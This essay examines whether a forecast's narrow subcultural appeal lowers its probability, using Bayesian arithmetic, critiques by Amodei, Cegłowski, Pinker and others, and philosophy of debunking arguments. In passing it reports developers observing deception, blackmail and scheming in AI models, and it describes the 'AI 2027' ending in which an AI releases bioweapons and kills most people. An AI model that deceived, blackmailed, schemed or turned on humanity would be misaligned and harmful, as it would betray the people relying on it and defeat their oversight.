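# Does a scenario's narrow subcultural appeal count against it? Taste and bias in AI forecasting

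## Where the argument comes from and what it claims

Forecasts about artificial intelligence range from a modest rise in productivity to immortality or human extinction. Some of the more extreme ones appeal strongly to a small group and to almost no one else, and critics often count this against them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a version of this complaint in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about how well things could go with AI. Amodei wrote that talk of radical AI futures often reads "like a fantasy for a narrow subculture, while being off-putting to most people".

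The line comes from a list of reasons why Anthropic talks more about AI's risks than about its benefits. Amodei thinks the small community that discusses radical AI futures does so in too "sci-fi" a tone, with uploaded minds (human minds copied onto computers), space exploration and a general cyberpunk feel. In Amodei's view, this tone makes readers take the claims less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable and how various social problems will work out. Amodei says explicitly that "the issue isn't whether the technologies described are possible or likely".

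If limited appeal made a future less likely, Amodei's own forecast would lose some probability too. It covers the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", meaning AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies. In that time, Amodei expects the defeat of most diseases and billions of people rising out of poverty. Near the end, Amodei concedes that many readers will find this an absurd fantasy and that some may not even want it, and then illustrates the values behind it with a science-fiction novel, Iain M. Banks's *The Player of Games*.

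So the inference from "this appeals to few people" to "this is less likely to happen" needs its own argument. People do make this inference, often without spelling it out, about both good and bad futures.

### Hope and doom

Fifteen months later, in January 2026, Amodei made the same complaint about the pessimists in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He warned against "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He argues that when public worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent. In his view, their language put people off because it recalled religion or science fiction, and they demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. A footnote links this criticism to the earlier essay, saying that prophecies of salvation and prophecies of doom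 are both unhelpful "for basically the same reasons".

Again, an unhelpful idea can still be likely. Amodei does think that belief in inevitable doom is false, but the case for that comes later in the essay and rests on the belief's content, not its religious tone. Amodei says the standard argument that AI systems will learn to seek power is a vague conceptual story with many hidden assumptions that has been mistaken for a proof. One remark in the doomerism passage even counts against judging a risk by its popularity. Amodei complains that politicians had moved on from AI risk to AI opportunity by 2025, although the technology "doesn't care about what is fashionable" and the danger had come closer.

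Some readers still saw an attack on people. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called "doomerism" a slur, or at least an ad hominem. He added that of course the future will sound like science fiction if people are building powerful AI. That seems right. If a technology is going to change a great deal, an accurate forecast of its effects will sound outlandish beforehand, so we can't tell much about a forecast's accuracy from how it sounds.

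Others apply the religious comparison to both sides. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, quotes Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, on "the rapture of the nerds", the idea that AI will either make us immortal or kill us all, with nothing in between. Kelly finds this "kind of silly", and he has a point about probability, since anyone who leaves out the middle of the range is making a forecasting error. Gilman's own comparison is mostly about motive. Gilman describes a small caste of initiates who expect a technical process to bring the last judgment soon, and who can cast themselves as prophets whether they predict superabundance or extinction.

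### Judging an idea by its believers

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski openly made the inference that Amodei avoided. He did so in an older talk, "The Idea That Eats Smart People", which he gave in Zagreb in October 2016 and posted on the website Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He was criticizing the book *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a machine could improve itself far past human intelligence and destroy us in pursuit of its own goals.

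Cegłowski offers two ways to assess a persuasive argument for something strange. Suppose people in funny robes come to your door and announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. Taking the inside view means questioning them about their evidence, and after an hour you may be persuaded. Taking the outside view means noticing the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and concluding that they belong to a cult, however good their argument sounded.

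Cegłowski then applies both views to AI risk. In the inside-view half, Cegłowski objects to Bostrom's premises: intelligence may not be a single quantity that anyone can increase, complex minds probably have complex motives, and the smartest person Cegłowski ever met mostly lay around playing World of Warcraft. The outside-view half is largely about the believers, including their grandiosity, their attachment to galactic expansion, and the four separate routes to immortality that their beliefs include. Cegłowski calls it all "a form of religion".

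There is a serious idea in here, and Cegłowski credits it to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. As a young man Alexander read one crank history after another and found each of them convincing. Then Alexander noticed that they contradicted one another, and stopped trusting the feeling of being convinced. Somebody who can't tell good arguments from bad ones in some field does better to look for other clues, and the company an idea keeps may be one of them. (Alexander is now a prominent voice warning about AI, so the principle evidently doesn't settle the matter.)

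Much of the outside-view half, though, isn't evidence about the future. Cegłowski opens it by asking what kind of person you become if you sincerely believe this stuff, then turns to megalomania at the top of the technology industry, mass data collection and the neglect of poverty in California. Those would be bad effects of the belief even if it were true. The part that bears on truth is Cegłowski's claim that more outlandish ideas gain more credibility among enthusiasts. If that incentive exists, the community will produce strange scenarios faster than the evidence warrants.

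The case for the outside view also relied partly on the state of AI in 2016. Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test with the technology of the day. In January 2026 Amodei listed deception, blackmail and scheming among the behaviors that developers had seen in actual AI models. These observations don't prove Bostrom right, but they give doubters evidence to examine besides the subculture of the people who believe him.

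Within months, the talk drew a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Gray (2017), in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, treated the two halves separately, addressing the inside-view objections in detail and leaving the structure of the discussion for the end. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) retold the talk's case almost ten years after it was given.

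A similar mixture appears in a passage by the psychologist Steven Pinker, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). Pinker wrote that the people who discuss AI as an existential threat share a bad habit "(not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist community and of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The habit is to start from a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious assumption after another. This is a legitimate objection about probability, because a chain of uncertain steps can't be more likely than its least likely step. It would apply equally to any group's reasoning, so the parenthesis about membership adds nothing to it.

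By September 2026 the dispute had become personal. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that only men's psychology explains the fear of AI and that people with unconventional lifestyles don't deserve trust on the subject. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, rejected the accusation, stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, and argued that attacking an idea is not attacking a person. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, addressed Pinker's four substantive arguments before turning to the question of honor. At least on paper, both agree that the substance should come first.

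### Narrow appeal, narrow acceptance and strangeness

Part of the trouble is that "only a subculture goes in for this" can mean several things.

A scenario has narrow appeal if it attracts or flatters one small community but few people outside it. Mind uploading is an example. In research that Neuroscience News described in *Sci-Fi Fans Enthusiastic For Digitizing the Brain*, people with more exposure to science fiction viewed the technology more positively, while traditionally religious people tended to react negatively. The appeal may be broadening, though. *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* reports that public awareness of the idea has hardly changed in recent years but that favorability has risen significantly. *study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes researchers who suspect that more people want immortality than anyone had imagined.

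A scenario has narrow acceptance when few people outside one community think it likely, whether or not anyone likes it. For example, in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, an AI releases biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030, most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, cites this ending as an example of what skeptics can't take seriously, and notes that Alexander, a coauthor of *AI 2027*, has put the chance of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three. Alexander's estimate doesn't come from wanting extinction to happen.

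The broader risk is also more widely accepted than it looks. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. That is far from accepting the *AI 2027* story, with its specific dates and events, and AI researchers are themselves a select group. Still, it's hard to describe a view that common in the field as belonging only to a subculture.

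A claim sounds strange only because it clashes with what people are used to. Cegłowski gives a good example, though it perhaps works against the talk's general argument. If you told a seventeenth-century alchemist that every star turns some elements into others, and that two handfuls of an artificial metal can destroy a city, it would sound like pure mysticism. Both claims are true, and anyone with a school education now accepts them, including the many people who wish the second were false.

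Of these, narrow acceptance is the most ordinary kind of evidence. If well-informed outsiders have examined a scenario closely and rejected it, that counts against it, regardless of anyone's taste. Their disbelief is much weaker evidence if they have never examined it. Narrow appeal is harder to treat as evidence, because liking or disliking a scenario isn't a judgment about whether it will happen.

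### Who is forecasting

Alexander's one in five is a credence, the probability that a person gives to a claim. People often start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. The robed visitors do badly by that standard because UFO cults have a poor record. For advanced AI, it's much less clear which past events are similar, and people with different backgrounds choose different ones.

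People in AI-risk circles think advanced AI could well kill or permanently disempower humanity. Many of them came out of the rationalist blogs, which Asterisk's *rat traps* traces to the comments section of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about cognitive biases. Eliezer Yudkowsky spun off LessWrong, the best-known rationalist forum, in 2009. Some people in these circles now work at AI companies. Gilman reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction this decade above ten percent.

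AI optimists and company leaders expect enormous benefits, and many of them have money or careers at stake. They overlap with AI-risk circles. Amodei wrote both the hopeful essay and the fearful one, and *Alarmist Intelligence*, by the columnist Prasannarajan (2026), presents Amodei as a source of the latest wave of doomerism, despite the warnings against it.

Superforecasters are people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term geopolitical questions. They did not need to know anything about AI to earn the title, so they are useful as outsiders, but it is unclear how far their skill carries over to AI.

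Economists tend to ask what will slow progress. Amodei writes that Tyler Cowen, an economist he considers a careful thinker, has raised the worry that social factors and a shortage of real-world data could mean better-than-human intelligence adds very little. Amodei doubts that Cowen fully holds this view.

AI skeptics such as Pinker and Cegłowski doubt that superintelligence will arrive in anything like the form the other groups imagine, and some skeptics think talk of it distracts from harms AI already causes. Skeptics have tastes and reputations too, and a forecast that nothing very dramatic will happen can suit them just as an apocalyptic forecast can suit others.

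### How appeal could bear on probability

If a scenario does have narrow appeal, the most obvious consequence is that endorsements from the people it appeals to are weaker evidence. You learn less when people who would love a certain future predict it than when someone indifferent to it does. Amodei worries about this for Anthropic, since AI companies that dwell on the benefits of AI can come off as propagandists. But a weak endorsement is not normally evidence against a scenario, so a listener who disregards it entirely just returns to the credence they had before hearing it.

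Appeal also filters which scenarios and arguments reach us. People write long scenarios, with dates and mechanisms, almost only about futures that fascinate them, and outsiders who find the subject silly seldom write rebuttals. A reader will therefore find many polished arguments for the exciting scenarios and few against them, and may mistake this imbalance for the state of the evidence. Readers can correct for this by giving less weight to the number and polish of the arguments, and by looking for scenarios and objections that nobody had a reason to write down.

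Finally, some futures need wide approval to happen. Amodei says that what AI can achieve is limited partly by legal requirements, the behavior of governments and people's willingness to change their habits. His examples are nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators, which worked technically but had much less impact than they could have because of regulation or misplaced fear. In such cases, a scenario's unpopularity lowers its probability directly, rather than by suggesting that its forecasters are biased. For example, a world in which most people upload their minds won't come about peacefully unless most people agree to it.

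How much narrow appeal matters depends on the scenario. A small group can build some technologies without anyone else's approval, and an AI wouldn't need approval to kill everyone. Public dislike of such a disaster lowers its probability only if people act on it, and they won't act unless they believe the disaster could happen. So a real danger would become more likely if few people believed in it.

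## How much narrow appeal can change a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a credence in light of new evidence, shows how much an endorsement loses when it comes from people who would love the scenario to come true. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so that a credence of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

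odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the credence in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

### Endorsements from people who like the idea

Suppose someone gives a scenario a credence of 10% and then learns that a community endorses it. The members have no particular feelings about the scenario, and they would endorse it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 8:9 and the credence rises to 47%.

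Now suppose the scenario flatters the community. Its members would still endorse it with probability 0.8 if it is true, but because they like it, they would also endorse it with probability 0.6 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is only 1.33, and the credence rises to 12.9%.

If the members liked the scenario even more, and would endorse it with probability 0.8 whether it was true or false, the ratio would be 1 and the credence would stay at 10%. So appeal can make an endorsement worthless as evidence, but this effect can't push the credence below where it started. That would require the community to be more likely to endorse the scenario when it is false than when it is true. Merely liking an idea doesn't have that effect, because people who love a scenario accept good evidence for it as well as accepting bad evidence too easily.

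This may explain why the inference from narrow appeal feels right to so many people. Someone who took the endorsement at face value, and only later found out how much the members enjoy the idea, should lower their probability from 47% to 12.9%. The discovery justifies this large drop only because it corrects an earlier overestimate.

The flattered community's endorsement may still be weak evidence for the scenario. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) disputes the view that a case built for a conclusion chosen in advance is no evidence, because convincing arguments are hard to make, and for many false claims a motivated person with ordinary resources can't make one. On dkl9's view, the ratio for a motivated group is usually a little above 1, as in the example.

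The same reasoning can also weaken the enthusiasts' case. Suppose the community would find a convincing argument with probability 0.9 if the scenario is true and 0.6 if it is false. If the members work on it for years and still have only a poor argument, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.4, and the credence falls from 10% to 2.7%. *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument*, a May 2023 LessWrong post, makes this point about people who argue that AI poses an existential risk. They have a lot to gain from being believed, so an unsatisfying argument from them might even count against the risk. The weakness of the argument lowers the credence, and the motive matters only because it makes them more likely to have found a better argument if there was one.

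The post also makes a more ingenious argument, about science fiction. We tend to hear about ideas either because they are sound or because they make good stories. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 ideas are sound, and that a fifth of the sound ideas and a fifth of the unsound ones make good stories. Someone who hears every idea that is sound or makes a good story, and no others, will hear 280. All 80 of those that make poor stories are sound, but only 20 of the 200 that make good stories are. Among the ideas this person hears, the ones that make good stories are therefore less likely to be sound.

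But 20 out of 200 is 10%, which is also the share of sound ideas in the original thousand. The person heard the idea because it is a good story, so hearing it is no evidence either way about whether it is sound, and the credence goes back to 10%. It would fall below 10% only if good stories in the original thousand were sound less often than dull ones, and that needs separate evidence.

### A hundred members are not a hundred witnesses

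Members of the flattered community shouldn't be counted as independent witnesses if they learned the idea from one another, or from the same few books and blogs. If they were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, ten of them would raise the credence from 10% to 66%, and a hundred would raise the odds to more than 300 billion to 1.

Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, work out the correction for a simple case. Each person's evidence follows a bell curve, and any two people's evidence overlaps to the same degree, ρ (the Greek letter rho), which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical evidence. Independent witnesses' likelihood ratios multiply, which is the same as adding up their logarithms. When the evidence overlaps, the sum of the logarithms has to be divided by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of people. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*,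 derives the same discount and expresses it as the number of independent reports that would carry as much information:

effective number = m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

In a "Sybil" attack on a computer network, one participant poses as many. With 100 members and a ρ of 0.5, the effective number is 1.98. Recruiting more members barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2. The model in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) has the same ceiling.

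With this discount, endorsements from a hundred flattered members raise the credence from 10% to 16.4%, while a single endorsement raises it to 12.9%. The 16.4% is rough because a yes-or-no endorsement doesn't follow a bell curve, and Bara warns that the discount is not generally correct outside the model. But 16% is so far from near-certainty that the exact formula hardly matters.

Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. All 14 are wrong on about one question in 20 million if their mistakes are independent, but on about one in 67 if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5.

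Bara tested the effect of overlap on a language model. Copies of the model read short memos about a fictional company and reported estimates of its revenue, which Bara then combined as if they were independent. With one report, the resulting 95% ranges contained the true figure 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, that fell to 26%. When 16 reports each came from a separate memo, treating them as independent worked as well as a method that allowed for overlap, so the shared memo caused the problem.

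Nobody knows ρ for a real community, and it is hard to infer from what the members say. Bara proves this with two reports that agree, each 70% reliable. If the second was copied from the first, the right credence is still 70%, but if they are independent, it is about 85%. The reports look the same in both cases, so no method that uses only the reports can give the right credence in both. Similar wording is also a poor guide to shared sources, because people who share a jargon may have reached their view separately, and people who sound nothing alike may all have read the same book. Bara also tested software that grouped reports by similarity. Its output changed a lot when the presentation changed, but hardly at all when the number of underlying sources changed fourfold.

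Philosophers disagree about how far to take this. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett argues that the weight of agreement depends on whether it was predictable. If we could have been certain in advance that twenty people would agree, their shared belief counts for no more than one person's. In *When experts disagree*, Coady criticizes a stronger principle, that believers who aren't independent add nothing. Coady finds this principle in Alvin Goldman's work on how novices should choose between experts, which is the subject of Goldman's *Experts* (2001).

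Bayes' rule seems to support Coady. Someone who learned an idea from a friend still adds some evidence if they checked it and would have dropped it had it failed, whereas someone who would have joined the community regardless adds none.

Srinivasan and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their beliefs. A bare belief mixes shared information with new information, and the listener can't separate them. Reasons let the listener count each piece of information only once, so the group pools its knowledge faster. With a hundred enthusiasts, this means counting the different reasons they give and ignoring how many people repeat each one.

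### When outsiders stay silent

If the flattered community again counts as a single source, the credence is 12.9%. Evidence from people whom the scenario doesn't flatter could push it below the original 10%. Suppose outsiders have looked into the matter and stayed silent, though they would be much more likely to speak up in support if the scenario were true. If their silence has probability 0.5 when the scenario is true and 0.9 when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 0.56, and the credence falls to about 7.6%.

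Yudkowsky argues, in a passage the economics site Econlib quotes with approval, that absence of evidence is always evidence of absence, though often only weak evidence. Some people deny this, but a credence has to equal the average of what it would become after seeing a sign and after not seeing it, weighted by how likely each is. In the example, there was about a 15% chance that the outsiders would support the scenario, which would have raised the credence to 43%. Anyone who would have raised their credence because of that support therefore has to lower it at least slightly when the outsiders are silent.

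How much the outsiders' silence should lower our credence depends on whether they have looked at the scenario. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that they have, and that they are certain to stay silent if they haven't. Then their silence has probability 0.95 if the scenario is true and 0.99 if it is false, and the credence falls only from 12.9% to 12.4%. The philosopher Sandy Goldberg, in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply, because he would have heard about it. Goldberg writes that this reasoning is safe only when the facts are easy to observe, competent reporters would publish them, and the reports would reach us. It works for the collapse of the Eiffel Tower, but much less well for a forecast about AI several decades ahead, which few outsiders have any professional reason to study.

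Outsiders may also have examined the scenario, agreed with it, and kept quiet because agreeing in public would make them look like cranks. If half of those who would have spoken up keep quiet for this reason, the probability of silence from outsiders is 0.75 if the scenario is true and 0.95 if it is false. The credence then ends at 10.5%, slightly above where it began.

Treating outsiders' silence as further evidence against a scenario also risks double counting. A scenario's tone can put outsiders off before they reach the evidence. Their silence is then another effect of its narrow appeal, and is very weak evidence about whether the scenario is true.

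### Extra details and public choice

Extra details lower a scenario's probability in the same way as the chains of assumptions that Pinker criticized. If the community's favorite version of the 7.6% scenario adds two details, each with an even chance of coming true given everything before it, that version has a probability of 1.9%. An equally uncertain but boring detail would lower the probability just as much as an exciting one. Appeal matters because it gives people a reason to add details that the evidence doesn't call for, so the parts of a story that its fans enjoy most are a good place to look for unsupported details. The other 5.7 percentage points belong to versions of the scenario that lack at least one of the two details, and a reader who laughs at the details should still take those versions into account.

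How much this matters for AI risk is disputed. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, leans toward thinking that an AI catastrophe requires several things to go wrong in sequence. Advocates usually reply that it could happen in many separate ways. Sempere notes that people who split the risk into successive steps, such as Joseph Carlsmith, tend to get lower estimates. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that this method is biased. Sempere felt social pressure to accept this argument outright, but would rather put some probability on the method being biased and some on the risk really depending on several steps.

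When a conclusion depends on many steps, a forecaster who is a little too doubtful about each step will be far too doubtful about the conclusion. Seven steps with a probability of 95% each give 70% overall, while seven steps at 80% give 21%.

A future that needs wide adoption has a further hurdle:

probability that it happens = probability that it is feasible × probability that people choose it if it is feasible

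Suppose the 7.6% was only the probability that some technology becomes feasible, and there is a 30% chance that enough people would then choose to use it. The probability that the scenario happens is then 7.6% × 30%, or about 2.3%. But if the original 10% already allowed for the public's reluctance, multiplying by 30% would count that reluctance twice.

The probability also depends on whose choice counts. If a few wealthy enthusiasts are enough to bring the future about, the second factor might be 90% and the result 6.8%. Strong appeal within a small group can even raise the probability, since the people who love an idea will fund it and work on it. One commenter on the LessWrong post about ridicule points out that science fiction influences what people try to build. In the commenter's examples, people did build tablets, but jetpacks and flying cars were too impractical despite many attempts.

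Sempere puts the chance that advanced power-seeking AI systems will be possible and affordable to build by 2070 at about 40%, and the chance of doom at about 10%. If doom requires such systems, these estimates imply roughly a one in four chance that, once they are feasible, everything else doom requires will also happen, including somebody deciding to build them.

### Judging the arguments themselves

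So far, the community's endorsement has served as a clue to evidence the reader hasn't seen. A reader who can examine that evidence directly may not need the clue. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If all we have is their word, we should trust the geologist far more. But if both then present full technical cases, with references that check out, and we know enough to follow them, the geologist has at most a minor advantage.

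Yudkowsky explains this with a sprinkler that runs for part of the night. Knowing that it is night makes a slippery sidewalk more likely, but only because the sprinkler might be on. Once we know that the sprinkler is on, the time of day tells us nothing more about the sidewalk. In the same way, if a claim is true there will tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments lead experts to believe it. Once we know the arguments, the experts' belief tells us nothing more:

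P(true, given the argument and the expert's belief) = P(true, given the argument)

This is called screening off, and it applies to taste as well as authority. If the neutral community and the flattered community present the same complete argument, and the reader can fully judge it, the reader should have the same credence in both cases, so the gap between 47% and 12.9% disappears. Still discounting the argument because of who likes it would be a form of the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin alone.

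But full screening off is rare. Yudkowsky concedes that a good authority is more likely to know about counterevidence the argument leaves out, and that judging a step in an argument can take intuitions built up over thirty years of work. The economist Robin Hanson went further in a comment, writing that full technical cases, given to people who can understand them, exist only in a few technical areas, and that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them.

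When we see only part of the evidence, it matters how that part was chosen. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) describes a coin that lands on one side two thirds of the time, with heads and tails equally likely to be the favored side. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. According to Yudkowsky, the probability that the coin favors heads could then be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

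If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing the results, the answer is 89%. If the speaker always reports every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the answer is 6%. If the speaker wants us to believe in heads, and would report three heads whenever there were at least three, the answer is 59%. The likelihood ratio in that last case is only 1.42, because a speaker who wants to report three heads can usually find them. The ratio for the flattered community is close to that, at 1.33, for much the same reason.

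Sempere thinks this kind of filtering affects the case for AI risk. A small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments about advanced AI, and no community has put the same effort into counterarguments. One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compares this to Christian apologetics, since Christianity has many more full-time defenders than opponents. People who think the case for AI risk is nonsense seldom stay to argue, so advocates can answer each newcomer's objection and get the impression that there are no good objections. The forecaster admits this doesn't make the view wrong, since defenders of evolution built up similar collections of arguments against creationism.

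Yudkowsky also warns against using the filter as an excuse to ignore any argument one dislikes. Someone who knows a dispute well, including the best arguments for their own side, has no reason to assume that more evidence for that side is hidden somewhere. The filter should worry people who are hearing about a subject for the first time and from only one side, which describes most people who come across a detailed AI scenario.

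A careful reader can usually check some parts of a long-range forecast, such as the arithmetic and the claims about what a cited experiment found. Once those parts are checked, it doesn't matter who produced them or why. Nobody can check in the same way whether the forecaster has considered everything important, or how far a trend will continue, so the filter and the forecaster's tastes still matter there.

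The early arguments for a fast takeoff, a sudden jump in AI from modest to overwhelming ability, are a good example. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, these arguments had significant gaps in the 2000s because their proponents hadn't yet addressed many arguments for a slower takeoff. When people later published such arguments, a number of readers became much more sympathetic to the slower view. A reader in 2005 could have understood the whole case for a fast takeoff without knowing which counterarguments it left out.

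One way to handle this is to separate the probability that an argument implies from the probability that the argument is right, as the LessWrong post's writer does in the comments. The writer estimates that Yudkowsky's model implies a 99% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, but gives the model only a 20% chance of being right. The writer then adds 40% for the possibility that the model is wrong and catastrophe happens for some other reason, for a total of about 60%. Suppose the writer learned that the uncheckable parts of the model came from people who loved its conclusion, and halved the 20% as a result. Assuming the same risk as before if the model is wrong, the total would fall only to about 55%.

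## Whether the origin of a belief bears on its truth

It makes sense to trust a forecast less because its authors loved the conclusion only if that love affected what they believed, and affected it for the worse. Philosophers call the reasoning behind this a debunking argument, which aims to show that a belief is unsupported because what caused it has no connection with its truth. Applied to a community and its favorite AI scenario, the argument runs:

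1. The members believe the scenario because it flatters them.
2. Whether the scenario flatters them has no connection with whether it will happen.
3. They have no sufficient independent support for it.
4. So they should give up the belief, or hold it with less confidence.

The conclusion is about how confident the members should be and leaves open whether the scenario will happen. A critic who infers from the belief's origin that the scenario won't happen commits the genetic fallacy. A man who expects his train to be late because of his horoscope has no good reason to expect it, but the train may still be late.

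### Bulverism

C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for explaining a belief away without first refuting it. A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) retells the story behind the word. Ezekiel Bulver, a boy Lewis invented, hears his father maintain, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh, you say that because you are a man." Ezekiel concludes that "refutation is no necessary part of argument" and that one can assume an opponent is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly.

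Lewis argues that "Bulverism" gets the order wrong, because you have to show that someone is wrong "before you start explaining why he is wrong" (quoted in Futility Closet, 2023). Suppose Lewis does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank. Someone who suspects wishful thinking can't tell whether he is right by studying his psychology. They have to check the arithmetic themselves, and if it is correct, his wishes don't matter.

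This is an objection to skipping the third premise, because a critic can't know that a community lacks independent support without examining the support it offers. Cegłowski does examine it in his talk, where he objects to Bostrom's premises as well as to the believers, but someone who repeats only his criticism of the believers is doing what Bulver did.

Lewis's example is convenient, though, because anyone can check a sum. Forecasts about AI also include claims that nobody can check, and for those the forecaster's wishes still matter.

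### What "because" means

The first premise is harder to establish than it looks. If people both like a scenario and believe it, the belief may have come first. Someone who becomes convinced that superintelligence is coming may take up the subject, make friends who study it, and grow attached to the scenario. Or taste may have led them to the question without deciding their answer. A teenager who loves science fiction and goes on to study machine learning might have had no view about superintelligence without the novels, but that could be true whether they become a believer or a skeptic. When nobody wants the scenario, as with the mass deaths in *AI 2027*, the critic also has to propose a subtler motive for believing it, such as the satisfaction of having predicted it.

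G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who grew up in a communist home in Montreal, worked out a more careful sense of "because" in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a lecture in the Gifford Archives that he published in 2000. Cohen imagines identical twins raised apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Catholic. When they meet, each already knows the other's arguments and how to answer them, so neither changes her mind. Then each realizes that she would almost certainly hold her sister's faith if they had grown up in each other's homes. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for them to keep their convictions, even though neither has heard a new argument.

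In Cohen's example, each twin has thought about her grounds and found them good. But the two sets of grounds are about equally good, so only upbringing explains why the twins differ. If we read the first premise this way, it is the claim that taste explains why a community's members disagree with equally well-informed people elsewhere. This is more modest and more plausible than claiming that the community ignores the evidence.

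In 1961 Cohen could have done graduate work at Harvard or Oxford, and he chose Oxford because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. There he learned to separate analytic truths, which are true just because of what the words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. O. Quine, denied that the distinction exists. Cohen worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided they were bad. But he noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly agreed with Quine, and he couldn't believe this was an accident. He found this "disturbing", because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

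Cohen uses cases like these to argue that many inherited beliefs are irrational. He holds that it isn't rational to believe one thing rather than another when you know you lack good reason to, and that you lack good reason if you can't justifiably think your grounds are better than those of someone who holds the other belief. Many people who believe what they were brought up to believe can see, if they are honest, that their grounds are no better. The argument doesn't apply to someone whose parents taught them that the earth is round. They would have believed it was flat if their parents had taught them that, but they can still say that the evidence for a round earth is overwhelming.

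Cohen wasn't sure the argument was sound, and Boot's essay *Paradoxes of Conviction*, which borrows Cohen's title, argues that it is fallacious. Two of the objections Cohen discusses bear on AI forecasting.

Believers often know a deeper case for their view than outsiders do. Cohen had often dismissed attacks on Marxism as superficial, and he thought he was right to. But that depth doesn't help someone who has every reason to think that the other side knows an equally deep case for its own view. AI risk may be different. If Sempere is right that no community has worked as hard on the counterarguments as AI-risk circles have on the arguments, then people in those circles have less reason to assume that their opponents have an equally deep case. But they can't be sure that nobody could build one.

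The other objection came from the political philosopher Brian Barry. Two people can see the same play and agree about its strengths and weaknesses, yet disagree about how good it is because they weigh these differently, and surely neither is irrational. Cohen replies that this depends on how they explain the disagreement. They can comfortably go on disagreeing if each thinks their own judgment is generally better, but it is odd for them to persist if they attribute the disagreement only to their backgrounds. Many disagreements about AI are like the one about the play. An economist and an AI researcher can accept the same facts about how fast AI is improving and how slowly businesses adopted earlier technologies, yet give them very different weights. More argument may not help much. AI-risk experts and superforecasters have debated at length without persuading each other.

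### When a cause is a reason to doubt

Every belief has causes, and many of them are harmless. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) starts with White's belief that a man called Tom has a baby boy. White believes this because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, an engineer might expect rapid progress in AI because they have watched it happen for ten years.

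The second premise concerns what Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls irrelevant factors, which influence someone's belief but don't bear on whether it is true. Taste usually fits this definition, but it can accompany knowledge, which does bear on the truth. People who enjoy thinking about advanced AI may know more about it than people who find it boring, so a critic who dismisses them for their enthusiasm may also be dismissing their knowledge.

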